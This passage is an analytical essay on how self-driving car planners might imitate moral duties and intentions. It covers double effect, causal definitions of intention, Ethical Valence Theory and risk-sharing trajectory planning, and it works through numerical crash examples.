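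People cope with such cases partly because they know what rules are for. A double yellow line often marks a stretch where drivers can't see far enough ahead to overtake. Gerdes and Thornton's planner partly accounts for this reason, since its designers can raise the penalty for crossing the line where visibility is poor. If they had used one fixed penalty, the planner would have treated a blind bend the same as a straight road across open fields.

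In 2025, Suryana and colleagues tried to connect planners to such reasons more directly by applying the tracking condition of meaningful human control, which requires a car's behaviour to align with human reasons, including people's values, intentions and expectations. The framework tested in the cyclist simulation adds a supervisor to an ordinary planner. When the planned path fits the reasons of drivers, cyclists and policymakers poorly, the supervisor prompts the planner to replan. This could let a car overtake a bicycle it has followed for far too long. Designers must still list the reasons in advance and put numbers on them, so an unlisted reason, such as the police officer's signal, affects neither the supervisor nor the planner.

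A planner also has no sense that a rule it broke still mattered. If a driver swerves over the line to avoid a child and forces an oncoming motorist to brake hard, she has done the right thing, but she may still raise a hand in apology or stop to check on the other driver. Philosophers call what remains of the overridden duty a moral residue. In the planner, the slack variable rises above zero during the swerve and returns to zero afterwards, and the violation has no effect on the next plan.

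Some of what people do after breaking a duty can become a separate rule. ITU (2021), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes a survey about an imaginary crash in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl called Molly and nobody sees it. People felt strongly that the car should stop, call the police and record the scene, and they seemed to value appropriate behaviour after a crash for its own sake. Engineers can program a car to do all three. They could also have it record every time a slack variable rose above zero, so that someone at the company could write to the motorist who had to brake.

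## How software can imitate intentions

A planner that compares paths by their total cost doesn't record whether a harm on the chosen path was a means to the plan's goal or a side effect. People often think this difference matters. Suppose a self-driving car's brakes fail as it comes down a hill at 14 m/s, and three people on a pedestrian crossing ahead can't get clear in time. To the left, a woman is sitting in a stationary car. Hitting her car would stop the self-driving car before the crossing but injure her. To the right, an empty lane runs past the crossing and then uphill, so the self-driving car would roll to a halt there, but it might hit a cyclist coming out of a side street.

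If hitting an unprotected person counts as 20 units of harm, staying on course counts as 60. The woman is protected by her car, so her injury counts as 6. The cyclist has a 0.3 chance of being in the way, so the expected harm of taking the lane is 0.3 × 20 = 6. A planner that only adds up harm would rate these last two plans equally. But taking the lane would still work if no cyclist were there, whereas the other plan works only if there is something to crash into.

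### Double effect

The doctrine of double effect, which historians usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, treats this difference as morally important. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, set out its conditions roughly as follows:

1. The action is not forbidden in itself.
2. Its good effects outweigh its bad effects by a large enough margin.
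3. The agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
5. The agent would rather not be in a situation that requires the action.

"Imitating Moral Duties and Intentions in Self-Driving Cars" cites a 2007 study in which people's choices in trolley problems fitted the doctrine regardless of their moral views or background. However, Greene's trapdoor case suggests that something else may also influence such choices.

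The fourth condition is easier to check with a counterfactual test, which is to consider whether the plan would still work if the person were absent. Pushing the large man off the footbridge uses him as a means, because nothing would stop the tram without him. Any injury to the cyclist is a side effect, because the lane would work at least as well if he weren't in it.

The test gives a less obvious answer about the woman. Her car would have stopped the runaway car just as well if she had left it where it was and gone into a shop, so the plan uses her car as a means without needing her body. To conclude that the plan uses her, one has to imagine removing her and her car together. One reason to treat them together is Woollard's suggestion that people see a car as an extension of its driver's body.

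Philosophers call a similar difficulty the problem of closeness. In Foot's 1967 article, which *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* describes as a discussion of abortion and double effect, a party of cave explorers with dynamite is trapped behind a large man stuck in the exit. It would be ridiculous for them to claim that they intended only to blow him to pieces and not to kill him. The woman's case is less extreme, because people are sometimes unhurt in a crash, but a developer who says that the software aimed only at her bumper is making the same kind of excuse.

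### Checking a plan with logic

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote the first four conditions in formal logic so that a theorem prover could check them. The inputs are formulas describing the situation, a number for how good or bad each effect is, a time horizon, the forbidden actions, and the agent's intentions. The output is whether the action complies with the doctrine.

The test for whether a bad effect is a means to a good one resembles the counterfactual test. The program deletes every formula that mentions anything involved in the bad effect. If the good effect then fails to occur, the bad effect was a means to it. The researchers tried this on two trolley problems in which killing one person saves two, counting each death as −1 and requiring a net benefit of more than 0.5. Switching the trolley to another track passed, but pushing a man in front of it failed, solely because of the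 fourth condition, which forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one.

In the failing-brakes case, steering into the empty lane passes the test because the car still misses the crossing after the program deletes the cyclist. The verdict on the other option depends on how an engineer writes down the bad effect, even though the crash is the same. If the formula is "the woman is injured", the program deletes her but leaves her car, and the plan passes. If it is "the woman is injured by her car's door", the program deletes the car too, and the plan fails.

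The method also can't represent uncertainty, so an engineer has to enter the cyclist as either hit or not hit. It is slow as well. The simulation of switching the trolley used 39 formulas and took 1.1 seconds, and the means test took another half a second. The runaway car would travel more than 22 m during the two steps. A faster computer would help, but describing a real street takes far more than 39 formulas. Developers could more realistically use such a program before release, to check responses they have already planned.

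Govindarajulu and Bringsjord leave the fifth condition for future work. A planner arguably meets it trivially, since its cost function would give a lower value if nobody were in danger, but this has little to do with the reluctance the condition describes. They also mention the philosopher Frances Kamm's looser doctrine of triple effect, which permits harm as a means if the agent doesn't explicitly intend it. That would excuse nearly everything a planner does, because its goals rarely include injuring anyone.

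Bentzen formalised a simple version of double effect in 2016. His approach was model-theoretic, meaning it defines when the doctrine's conditions are true in a model of a situation. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call it an important first step but point out that it had no computational implementation. An engineer could use such a definition to classify a model of the failing-brakes case, but would first have to build the model and write a program to classify it.

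### Intention in a causal model

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, don't require anyone to supply a list of intentions. They derive intentions from four inputs: a causal model, made of variables and the equations that link them; the probabilities of different situations; a utility for each outcome; and a reference set of alternative actions. Roughly, an agent who does *a* intends an outcome if the agent would not have done *a* had it made no difference to that outcome. To test this, one fixes the outcome as *a* would leave it and looks for an alternative that has become at least as good:

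U(a) ≤ max U(a′, with O fixed as under a)

Here *a′* ranges over the reference set, and O is a minimal set of outcomes for which the inequality holds. O can contain several outcomes, because an agent may have two aims that would each have been enough reason to act. The output is a list of intended outcomes.

Suppose the car steers into the woman's car, and the only alternative in the reference set is staying on course. In the model, the impact causes both her injury and the stop. Lower cost means higher utility, so an outcome is intended if holding it fixed reduces the cost of staying on course to 6 or less.

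| Outcome fixed while the car stays on course | What happens | Cost | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The car hits three pedestrians | 60 | |
| The woman's injury | The car hits three pedestrians, and she is hurt too | 66 | No |
| The stop before the crossing | Nobody is hurt | 0 | Yes |
| The impact with her car | She is hurt and the car stops | 6 | Yes |

In this model, the car intends the impact and the stop but not the injury. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get the same result for a trolley case called loop, in which a man's body on a side track stops the trolley. They show that the result depends on the choice of variables. If a single variable stands for both the impact and the injury, fixing that variable also stops the car, the cost falls to 6, and the injury becomes intended. They think one variable is appropriate for an agent who can't imagine hitting the man without killing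 him. Software can't imagine anything, so the modeller has to choose the variables, perhaps using crash data on how often people in stationary cars escape such an impact unhurt. The cyclist's injury stays unintended on any reasonable choice of variables, because hitting him doesn't help keep the car off the crossing.

The reference set can change the result just as much. If the chance of hitting the cyclist rises to 0.35, the lane costs 7 and the planner steers into the woman's car. When that choice is compared only with taking the lane, saving the pedestrians no longer counts as an aim, because both options save them. The only intended outcome is the cyclist's escape, and even the impact with the woman's car counts as unintended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including the default action and whatever society regards as the moral choice. That makes the result less arbitrary, but someone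 has to specify the moral choice before the calculation starts.

### Actions that state their reasons

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, start from reasons. They argue that every action rests on reasons and therefore has a conditional form, which suits programming:

C₁ ∧ C₂ ⇒ A

The arrow means that the agent takes C₁ and C₂ together as sufficient reason for doing A. In their example, a man would like a new watch and can get away with stealing one, so he steals it. Their generalisation test is whether he could rationally believe that his reasons would still apply if everyone who had them did the same. He couldn't, because shops would then lock their watches away.

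Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, apply the test to an ambulance that uses its siren whenever doing so would save time, even when there is no emergency. If all ambulances did this, other drivers would probably start to ignore sirens, which would then no longer save time.

The inputs are a plan, including the agent's reasons for it, and facts about how the world would respond. The output is whether the plan is permissible. The plan must state the reasons as generally as possible, so a developer couldn't make a bad rule pass by adding irrelevant conditions, such as limiting it to blue cars.

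For the failing brakes, one plan is "if the brakes have failed, people are ahead and another vehicle would stop the car, steer into that vehicle". This seems to pass the generalisation test because brake failures are rare, so there would still be vehicles to steer into if every car followed the rule. The plan to take the empty lane also passes, so the test doesn't distinguish between the two plans.

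A further principle, respect for autonomy, does separate them. It rules out a plan that the agent is bound to believe is incompatible with other people's ethical plans, unless they have given informed consent. Kim and colleagues imagine a pedestrian who dashes in front of a car while another car follows close behind. The first driver may brake, because braking might not cause a rear-end collision, but must not carry on without braking, because the driver can't rationally believe that the pedestrian will escape serious injury. By the same reasoning, the runaway car must not stay on course, and it must not steer into the woman's car if that is certain to injure her seriously. It may steer into the lane, because it might miss the cyclist.

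Most defenders of double effect would want this verdict, but it depends on whether the harm is certain, not on whether it is a means. Kim and colleagues accept that braking would be permissible even if it were unlikely to avoid the rear-end crash. An action with a 95% chance of killing the cyclist would therefore be permissible too, and so would steering into the woman's car if she had a small chance of escaping unhurt. Only then would their third principle, which compares total expected utility, decide between the two. A usable version would need a threshold for acceptable risk.

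### What a total cost leaves out

Planning software of the kind Gerdes and Thornton describe contains predictions and a cost function, but it doesn't label any effect as a means. In the failing-brakes example, it calculates two costs, both 6. To imitate an intention, engineers must either attribute one to the planner based on its behaviour or add a separate checker with its own description of means and ends.

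Some older planners make intentions easy to imitate. A STRIPS planner, named after a program from around 1970, works towards an explicit goal through actions with stated preconditions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest that an effect counts as a means if a later action in the plan requires it. A partially observable Markov decision process, like the one Thornton used at a pedestrian crossing, has only a reward to maximise. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest breaking its states into separate variables and adding explicit goals.

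They deny that a checker can always work out intentions from utilities. Most people would put a high value on winning a million dollars but don't intend to win it, because they know they probably can't. They also imagine two driving systems with the same utilities, one of which has learned to like killing dogs. Each has to hit either a human or a dog and hits the dog, but only the system that hasn't learned to like killing dogs complies with double effect. The money example is good, though Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can accommodate it because their inputs include probabilities. The dog example is less convincing. If one system likes killing dogs, it should sometimes swerve towards a dog on an empty road, which would mean that the two systems never had the same utilities.

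Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, look for evidence of this sort in behaviour. They compare the probability P that a driving program will cause an event with the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable program could have produced:

intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The denominator is the scope of agency, which measures how much influence the car had. If the scope averages at least 0.5, a quotient of 0.75 or more counts as evidence of intention, and 0.25 or less as evidence against it.

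In their simulation, a car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road after a parked truck has blocked its view. The quotient was 0.73, but the scope was only 0.18, so they drew no conclusion. They then varied the ice, the truck and the pedestrian's caution. Over 21 scenarios, the quotient was about 0.85 and the scope reached 0.5, which counted as evidence that the program meant to hit the pedestrian. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which presents a later version of the analysis, confirms that the programmers had instructed the program to hit the pedestrian if it could. Of two other programs, one scored 0.14 and the other scored 0.53, which was still inconclusive after 100 scenarios.

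The method detects a program that pursues a collision, but it can't distinguish a means from a side effect. Steering into the woman's car maximises the runaway car's chance of hitting her, and taking the lane maximises its chance of hitting the cyclist, so the quotient is 1 in both cases. Only the low scope of 0.3 prevents a finding of intention in the cyclist's case. If he were more likely than not to appear, the method would report that the car meant to hit him.

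More varied scenarios would help if they removed people or vehicles, because a developer could then run the counterfactual test in a simulator without looking inside the planner. If the cyclist is removed, the self-driving car should still take the lane. If the woman's car is removed, the self-driving car should stop steering left. If only the woman is removed, the self-driving car would steer left even more readily, because the crash would no longer injure anybody. The test would also work on a neural network with no explicit cost function, provided the simulator was realistic enough.

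*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) extends the formal definitions of intention to reinforcement-learning systems, which learn from rewards, and to agents built on language models. In the practical version given in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), an agent intends an outcome if it would have chosen differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. If the pedestrians' safety were guaranteed, the runaway car would have no reason to hit anything, so saving them is intended. Guaranteeing the woman's injury would not remove its reason for steering into her car, so injuring her is not intended. This agrees with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's first result, and the closeness problem remains.

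*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a test of how far a system behaves like something with intentions. Evaluators rate its purpose, foresight, volition, persistence over time and coherence from 0 to 4, then average the scores. A self-driving car might get 4 for purpose and for coherence, 2 for foresight and 1 for each of the others, an average of 2.4. That would put it at the middle of five levels, for which Chiappetta and Mahari recommend safeguards such as structured logging. The score would be the same whichever person the car hit, so it can guide oversight but can't show what the car intended in a particular crash. Chiappetta and Mahari stress that nobody has validated the test yet.

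### The car's intention or its designers'

Even a reliable label of intention might describe the people who made the car's software rather than the car. Hooker and Kim regard the human programmer as the agent, and Kim and colleagues say that the "driver" of an autonomous vehicle is the designer of its software. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* similarly counts an outcome as intentional if the algorithm was structured to cause it.

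A developer who writes an explicit rule such as "if the brakes fail, steer into the nearest vehicle" intends to use other people's vehicles as brakes. If a general cost function produces the same manoeuvre, the developers may never have thought of it. They intended to reduce harm, and at most foresaw that the software would sometimes do so in ways that harm a bystander. In that case, the label "means" describes how the manoeuvre works, not anyone's state of mind. Whether the car itself could have real intentions depends on the dispute about functionalism, which a score cannot resolve.

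Developers can still be blamed for an outcome they did not intend. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, blame depends mainly on how much an action raised the probability of the outcome, and it is reduced if the alternatives had serious drawbacks. That probability may be the one a careful person would have assigned. They give the example of a doctor who prescribes a harmful drug because he was too lazy to read the warnings. Developers who never simulated a brake failure are in a similar position.

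Intention has a more definite role in law. In *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity* (2017), the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio discusses the Anglo-American prohibition on intentional killing outside self-defence. An English court applied it in 1884, convicting two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing a cabin boy to eat him, although they might otherwise have starved. If the impact killed the woman, who was not attacking anybody, a company that had deliberately programmed its cars to stop this way could not easily defend the rule by pointing to the three pedestrians it saved. The company also could not plead panic, as a human driver might, because its engineers had months to think.

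The company might reply that it intended only to hit her car. English law partly rules out this excuse, because a jury may find that a defendant intended a death he knew was virtually certain. Taking the lane seems different, since the cyclist would probably not be there. But a manufacturer with a million cars can be almost certain that a rule like this will eventually kill some cyclist. That near-certainty can't be enough for intentional killing, or every company that sells ordinary cars would be guilty of it. The distinction probably has to depend on what the rule does to an identifiable person at the moment the car applies it.

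Designers can avoid some of these puzzles with a constraint that forbids the car from stopping itself by steering into an occupied vehicle. Under D'Amato and colleagues' principle, which has much the same effect, a car may not breach its duty of care to one person to resolve a conflict with another. The planner then only has to determine whether anybody is in the stationary car, though its cameras may not be able to detect this.

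## Weighing road users' claims without moral judgment

When every path that avoids steering into an occupied vehicle still endangers somebody, the planner has to compare one person's safety with another's. Ethical Valence Theory is a method for making this comparison in software that has no moral agency. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) presents the method for unavoidable crashes, and *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, written by most of the same team, extended it three years later.

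### Machines that act without a command

Evans and colleagues argue that even if a car has no moral agency, its software needs more from ethics than ordinary product safety, because the car is a spontaneously acting machine. A normal coffee machine responds to a coin, and one that adjusted the strength of the coffee to the time of day would still be responding to a command. Their imaginary coffee machine picks its own customers, so it starts its actions itself. It can't choose its aims, which are fixed by an algorithm, but nobody tells it when to act or whom to serve. A self-driving car also brakes, pulls out and gives way without being told to, and people will object if it favours some of them.

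They divide the ethics of such machines into two parts. Structural ethics concerns how people design and run the system, including whether they are open about its limits, respect privacy and accept responsibility for it. A manufacturer that hides what its cars can't do, or collects data about passers-by without their consent, fails this standard. Tactical ethics concerns what the machine does to people whose claims conflict. Suppose the coffee machine has one dose of sugar left, its customer is very thirsty, and someone with dangerously low blood sugar is beside him. However transparent the company is, one of them will go without. A tactical rule might be "first come, first served, unless someone's health is at risk". For cars, they mention a rule that always puts a child pedestrian's safety ahead of the passengers'.

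### Claims and valences

Everyone near the car has a claim to safety simply by being there, and the worse a collision would injure someone, the stronger their claim. A claim is a reason that other reasons can outweigh. In ordinary driving the car has good reason to protect its passenger, but a pedestrian it is about to hit may have a stronger claim.

Evans and colleagues took part of this structure from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which judges a moral principle by whether anyone could reasonably reject it. Like Scanlon, they compare people one at a time, so many small claims can't together outweigh a large one. Scanlon expects whoever acts to examine the principles, but in their theory the designers do that beforehand and the car applies whichever principle they chose. The theory also allows for a special claim by the passenger, who may see the car as acting on her behalf.

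In Ethical Valence Theory, claims are supposed to represent what morality requires, while valences, which are ranks given to types of road user, represent what the public will accept. The term "valence" comes from a 1938 theory of driving by James Gibson and Laurence Crooks. *Ethics in the design of automated vehicles*, by Dogan, Chatila and colleagues, cites that theory for the idea that drivers see possible actions as more or less hazardous. One sample ranking puts pedestrians aged 18 or under first, then pedestrians aged 65 or over, young car passengers, old car passengers, adult pedestrians and finally adult car passengers. When vehicles carry several people, the vehicle with more high-ranking people comes first.

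The sample ranking draws on surveys in which Western respondents preferred to spare the young and the vulnerable. But it places a seventy-year-old wearing a seat belt above a forty-year-old on foot, which is hard to square with protecting the vulnerable. German guidelines would also rule out using age, though Evans and colleagues think a ranking by vulnerability alone might comply. Age could also count twice. Old people are more likely to die in a given collision, which strengthens their claim, and a valence for old age would then add to that effect or cancel it out.

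Rankings can also change how people behave. Noah Goodall, whom Evans and colleagues discuss, imagines a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Hitting the helmeted rider would do less harm but give other riders a reason not to wear helmets, while hitting the other rider would look like punishment for not wearing one. Evans and colleagues suggest that designers might do best to ignore helmets, even though helmets affect how badly a rider would be hurt.

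### Harm, probability and the moral profile

In the 2020 version, an ordinary planner drives the car until no available action satisfies three duties: not to endanger the passengers, not to endanger anyone else, and to obey traffic law. The ethical software then estimates the harm that each possible collision would do to each person:

h = c · |v_f − v_i|

Here v_i is the person's velocity just before the collision, v_f the velocity just after it, and c a constant for physical vulnerability. For two vehicles, v_f follows from the conservation of momentum:

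m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ = (m₁ + m₂)v_f

People in the lighter vehicle therefore undergo the larger change. A pedestrian simply takes on the car's velocity. The model assumes that the car doesn't slow down at all when it hits one, so its passengers suffer no harm. The vulnerability constant is

c = 1/(1 − P)

where P is the probability of a serious injury at that change of velocity.

The car may not end up exactly where it steers, so the software averages the harm over the possible results of each action:

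expected harm = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · h(s, a, s′)

The term p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a takes the car from state s to state s′. In the simulation, a manoeuvre usually had a 0.8 chance of going as planned and a 0.1 chance of producing each neighbouring result.

The last step applies a moral profile, a rule that determines whose harm to minimise. Under risk-averse altruism, the car protects the highest-ranking road user unless this puts its passengers at severe risk. Under threshold egoism, it protects its passengers unless this puts a higher-ranking road user at severe risk. Severe risk begins at a change of velocity of 6.94 m/s for a pedestrian and 7.78 m/s for someone in a frontal crash.

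Evans and colleagues simulated a car that can swerve left into a small oncoming car, carry on into a pedestrian or swerve right into a wall. The pedestrian ranks first, the people in the oncoming car second and the self-driving car's passengers last.

| Initial speed | Collision with | Change of velocity (m/s) | Expected harm to passengers | Expected harm to pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | Oncoming car | 23.1 | 7.02 | 1.57 |
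| 15 m/s | Pedestrian | 14.1 | 2.46 | 12.57 |
| 15 m/s | Wall | 14.2 | 12.64 | 1.57 |
| 7.5 m/s | Oncoming car | 14.87 | 4.08 | 0.56 |
| 7.5 m/s | Pedestrian | 5.63 | 1.12 | 4.51 |
| 7.5 m/s | Wall | 6.07 | 4.86 | 0.56 |

At 15 m/s, all three collisions are severe. The altruistic car stops protecting the pedestrian and hits her, because that is safest for its passengers. The egoistic car hits the wall, because the people outside it take priority over its passengers and would be at severe risk. At 7.5 m/s, their choices reverse. The altruistic car hits the wall, and the egoistic car hits the pedestrian at about 20 km/h to spare its passengers a crash at about 22 km/h, even though the model does not count that crash as severe.

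The altruistic profile is not very altruistic, because it stops protecting the pedestrian at high speed, when she most needs protection. The sharp threshold makes this worse. If either collision would happen at 7.7 m/s, the car hits the wall, but at 7.8 m/s, less than half a kilometre an hour faster, it hits the pedestrian.

The harm formula does little to protect the pedestrian either. Hitting her at 15 m/s does her 15.71 units of harm, and hitting the wall does the passengers 15.80. Dividing each figure by its change of velocity gives a vulnerability constant of about 1.11 in both cases, so the formula treats a person on foot as no more fragile than someone wearing a seat belt. Any extra protection for her has to come from the valences and thresholds. Evans and colleagues admit that harm estimates are rough because crash databases lack the necessary detail, and that the car may escape one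 dilemma only to enter another. The simulation also gives the car everyone's exact position, which no real car has.

### Other rules, and ordinary driving

The same team had tried three rules without valences in *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (de Moura, Chatila and colleagues, 2020). They simulated a car that pulls out to avoid two pedestrians and meets an oncoming vehicle. Under a utilitarian rule, the car chose the action with the least total expected harm. A contractarian rule, inspired by John Rawls, started from the most equal distribution of harm, then reduced the largest harm as far as possible without increasing anyone else's. An egalitarian rule multiplied each person's expected harm by a measure of inequality before adding the results together.

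The car hit a pedestrian under all three rules, at 3.1 m/s under the utilitarian rule, 4 m/s under the contractarian and 4.5 m/s under the egalitarian. The action with the best egalitarian score was predicted to hit both pedestrians, presumably because that spread the harm more evenly. Because speeds were so low, the team set the vulnerability constant to 1 for everyone. The calculation was also far too slow for a real car, taking 60 seconds, or 802 seconds when the planner looked one step further ahead.

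Evans and colleagues added valences to these rules as weights. The utilitarian rule, for instance, chooses the action a that minimises

Σ wᵢ · hᵢ(a)

where hᵢ(a) is person i's expected harm and wᵢ the weight that person's valence provides. The new contractarian rule minimises the largest weighted harm while keeping everyone else's below a danger threshold. It also forbids the car to break the traffic code or to involve bystanders, for example by driving onto the pavement.

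The utilitarian version adds up harms across people, which abandons one of the theory's original commitments. Suppose a bus can avoid a crash that would do a pedestrian 0.26 units of expected harm, but only by braking so hard that each of its 30 passengers suffers 0.01. The passengers' total is 0.30, so under equal weights the bus would crash to spare its passengers a few bruises. The 2020 version compared people one at a time to prevent this kind of result.

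In 2023 the team also used valences in ordinary driving. The planner's reward for an action includes

s_conseq = s_traf + Σ wᵢ · s_prox,i

The first term penalises traffic offences, and each s_prox,i penalises getting too close to road user i. If a cyclist's claim outranks the passengers', a higher weight on the cyclist's term makes the car slow down or keep further away. This is probably the theory's most useful feature, because cars overtake cyclists far more often than they have to choose whom to hit. But it fits poorly with the team's view that ordinary driving falls under structural ethics alone, because a passenger in a hurry and a nervous cyclist have conflicting claims even when nobody is about to crash.

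### Sharing out risk by several principles

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) treats every manoeuvre the same way, whether or not a crash is coming. Its planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each would pose to each road user. It then sorts the paths into four levels of validity and chooses the best-scoring path from the best level available.

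Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by its harm, R = p · H. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the change of velocity, which for road user A in a collision with B is

Δv_A = m_B/(m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α)

where α is the angle between their directions of travel. If a 1,500 kg car at 14 m/s runs into the back of a cyclist riding at 5 m/s, and he and his bicycle weigh 90 kg, his velocity changes by 8.5 m/s and the car's by 0.5 m/s. A second formula turns this into harm:

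H = 1/(1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The researchers fitted the constants to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and people outside them. One constant, c_area, depends on where the impact occurs. They left out age, sex and damage to property, and did not decide whether death is worse than a disabling injury. For each path, a person's risk is the highest value of p · H at any moment along it.

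The car may take a path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk only if no path stays below it. Geisslinger and colleagues give the example of a car behind cyclists, which must wait if overtaking would be too risky. To illustrate with invented numbers, if overtaking carried a 0.2% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.4, the risk would be 0.0008. If the maximum were 0.0005, the car would stay behind. The researchers don't propose a maximum. They see the current risk from human drivers as a starting point, but expect the public to demand considerably more safety from machines.

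Among valid paths, the planner adds costs for risk, comfort and journey time. A cyclist whose risk is just under the maximum can therefore still lose out to a passenger in a hurry. If no path is valid, only risk counts. The cost of risk combines four principles:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

- J_B is the average risk to all road users.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
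- J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1.
- J_R = Σ rᵢRᵢ, where rᵢ is person i's share of responsibility for the danger.

Each principle compensates for a weakness in another. Average risk can be low even when one person faces a very high risk, which J_E and J_M penalise. A planner that optimised only for equality could put everybody in equal danger, which J_B discourages.

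The responsibility term gives less weight to the risk of people who cause danger by breaking traffic rules, driving heavy vehicles or failing to use the room they had. It is partly meant to deter pedestrians from stepping out because they know the car will brake. Geisslinger and colleagues accept Kauppinen's point that a pedestrian may run into the road out of carelessness or because someone is chasing her, and that a car probably can't detect which. They keep each person's responsibility, rᵢ, below 1 so that nobody's risk drops out entirely, and they intend the formula never to reward the car for endangering a responsible person. But the printed formula can do so, because J_B divides each person's risk by the number of people and J_R doesn't. With two people on the road, the risk to a cyclist whose responsibility is 0.6 would have a weight of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 in those two terms, so increasing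 it would lower the total cost unless the other principles prevented it. Averaging J_R as well would solve the problem.

The researchers compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. All three drove through 2,000 simulated scenarios in towns, in the countryside and on motorways. Some were recordings of real traffic, and the team built others to be dangerous. The ethical planner gave its principles equal weight but left out responsibility, because the simulated road users didn't react to the car.

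Most risks were close to zero, so the researchers looked at the 100 highest for each group. The ethical planner exposed the car's passengers to about the same risk as the selfish planner did, and exposed other people to less. Pedestrians and cyclists benefited most, and their risk fell by more than the passengers' risk rose. In the simulated crashes, however, the total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under both planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attributed this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes.

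That second result deserves more weight than the researchers give it. The planner minimises estimated risk, so a fall in estimated risk is unsurprising. Collisions, even simulated ones, are a more independent check, and they showed no clear benefit for the people the planner was meant to protect. The comparison was also easy, because neither rival had a fixed limit such as a 1.5 m gap to cyclists. The study therefore can't show whether sharing out risk works better than a few firm constraints. The researchers planned to test the software on public roads in a research vehicle called EDGAR, according to their university in Munich (TUM, 2023).

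Later work has questioned how to measure this kind of fairness. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) points out that ethics is harder to define and measure objectively than safety or travel time. It proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all road users, for example to minimise the cyclist's risk instead of the car's.

### A pedestrian, a passenger and five rules

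In an invented example, a pedestrian steps out in front of a car with one passenger. If the car brakes in a straight line, the expected harm is 0.26 to the pedestrian and 0.01 to the passenger. If it swerves towards a wall, the expected harm is 0.10 to the pedestrian and 0.20 to the passenger. The table shows how five rules score the two options. Under each rule, the car takes the option with the lower score.

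| Rule | Brake | Swerve | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm | 0.27 | 0.30 | Brake |
| Harm to the worst-off person | 0.26 | 0.20 | Swerve |
| Total harm, with the pedestrian's counted double | 0.53 | 0.40 | Swerve |
| Harm to the worst-off person, with the passenger's counted 1.5 times | 0.26 | 0.30 | Brake |
| Average harm plus the difference between the two people | 0.385 | 0.25 | Swerve |

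Minimising the total favours braking, and protecting the worst-off person favours swerving. A valence can reverse either result, and it doesn't have to be large. Under the first rule, the car swerves as soon as

0.26w + 0.01 > 0.10w + 0.20

where w is the pedestrian's weight. This is true for any w above about 1.19. Under the second rule, the car brakes once the passenger's weight exceeds 1.3.

Small errors in the estimates matter just as much. The two totals differ by only 0.03, so if the actual harm to the pedestrian from braking were 0.30 units, the car would swerve under the first rule even without any valence. Designers debating whether a pedestrian's weight should be 1.1 or 1.2 might be arguing about a difference that the car can't measure.

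The last row uses two of the ethical trajectory planner's four principles, treating expected harm as risk. The planner's principle of the greatest harm needs more information because it doesn't account for probability. Suppose the car has a 52% chance of hitting the pedestrian if it brakes and a 20% chance if it swerves, and a collision would do her 0.5 units of harm either way. The planner would score both options at 0.5 on this principle, although swerving cuts her chance of being hit by more than half.

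### Whether this is driving without ethics

The car with the doubled weight swerves after comparing 0.53 with 0.40, without understanding either number. In this sense, Evans and colleagues are right that the car drives without ethics. But people chose to count the pedestrian double and to use a total rather than protect the worst-off person. Another team with the same estimates could have made the car brake, and the passenger could fairly complain if neither team could explain its choice.

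Evans and colleagues largely accept this. They attribute moral agency to the designers, manufacturers and others responsible for the car, and they consider choosing a rule and justifying it to society harder than programming it. So "without ethics" accurately describes what happens inside the car, but it is misleading about the driving as a whole.

Other researchers call very similar software a moral agent. In their early plan for the project that produced Ethical Valence Theory, Dogan and colleagues described the car as a "modular artificial moral agent" with a limited set of goals. They also proposed a special "self" value for cars carrying people, since passengers might not share an ethic of self-sacrifice. Poszler, who helped design the ethical trajectory planner, writes in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (2024) that companies create artificial moral agents when they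 program such decisions. The label doesn't affect how a car drives, but dropping it makes it harder for a manufacturer to claim that the car made the decision. That is a good reason to drop it, provided that nobody then mistakes the weights for a purely technical matter.

A more serious weakness of Ethical Valence Theory is that it provides no basis for deciding which policy is right. It offers no grounds for objecting to the egoistic car that hits a pedestrian at 20 km/h to spare its passengers a minor crash. Evans and colleagues reply that they intended a framework rather than a final answer. It can accommodate many moral positions, be used to test which ones the public accepts, and be revised as laws and attitudes change. That is reasonable for a research tool, but a manufacturer has to pick a profile before selling the car, and the framework would permit almost any choice. De Moura and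 colleagues don't favour any of their three rules, but they suggest a partial remedy. They want to add firm prohibitions because some actions may be unjustifiable even when they minimise harm. An obvious candidate would be a ban on hitting a pedestrian to prevent minor injuries to passengers.

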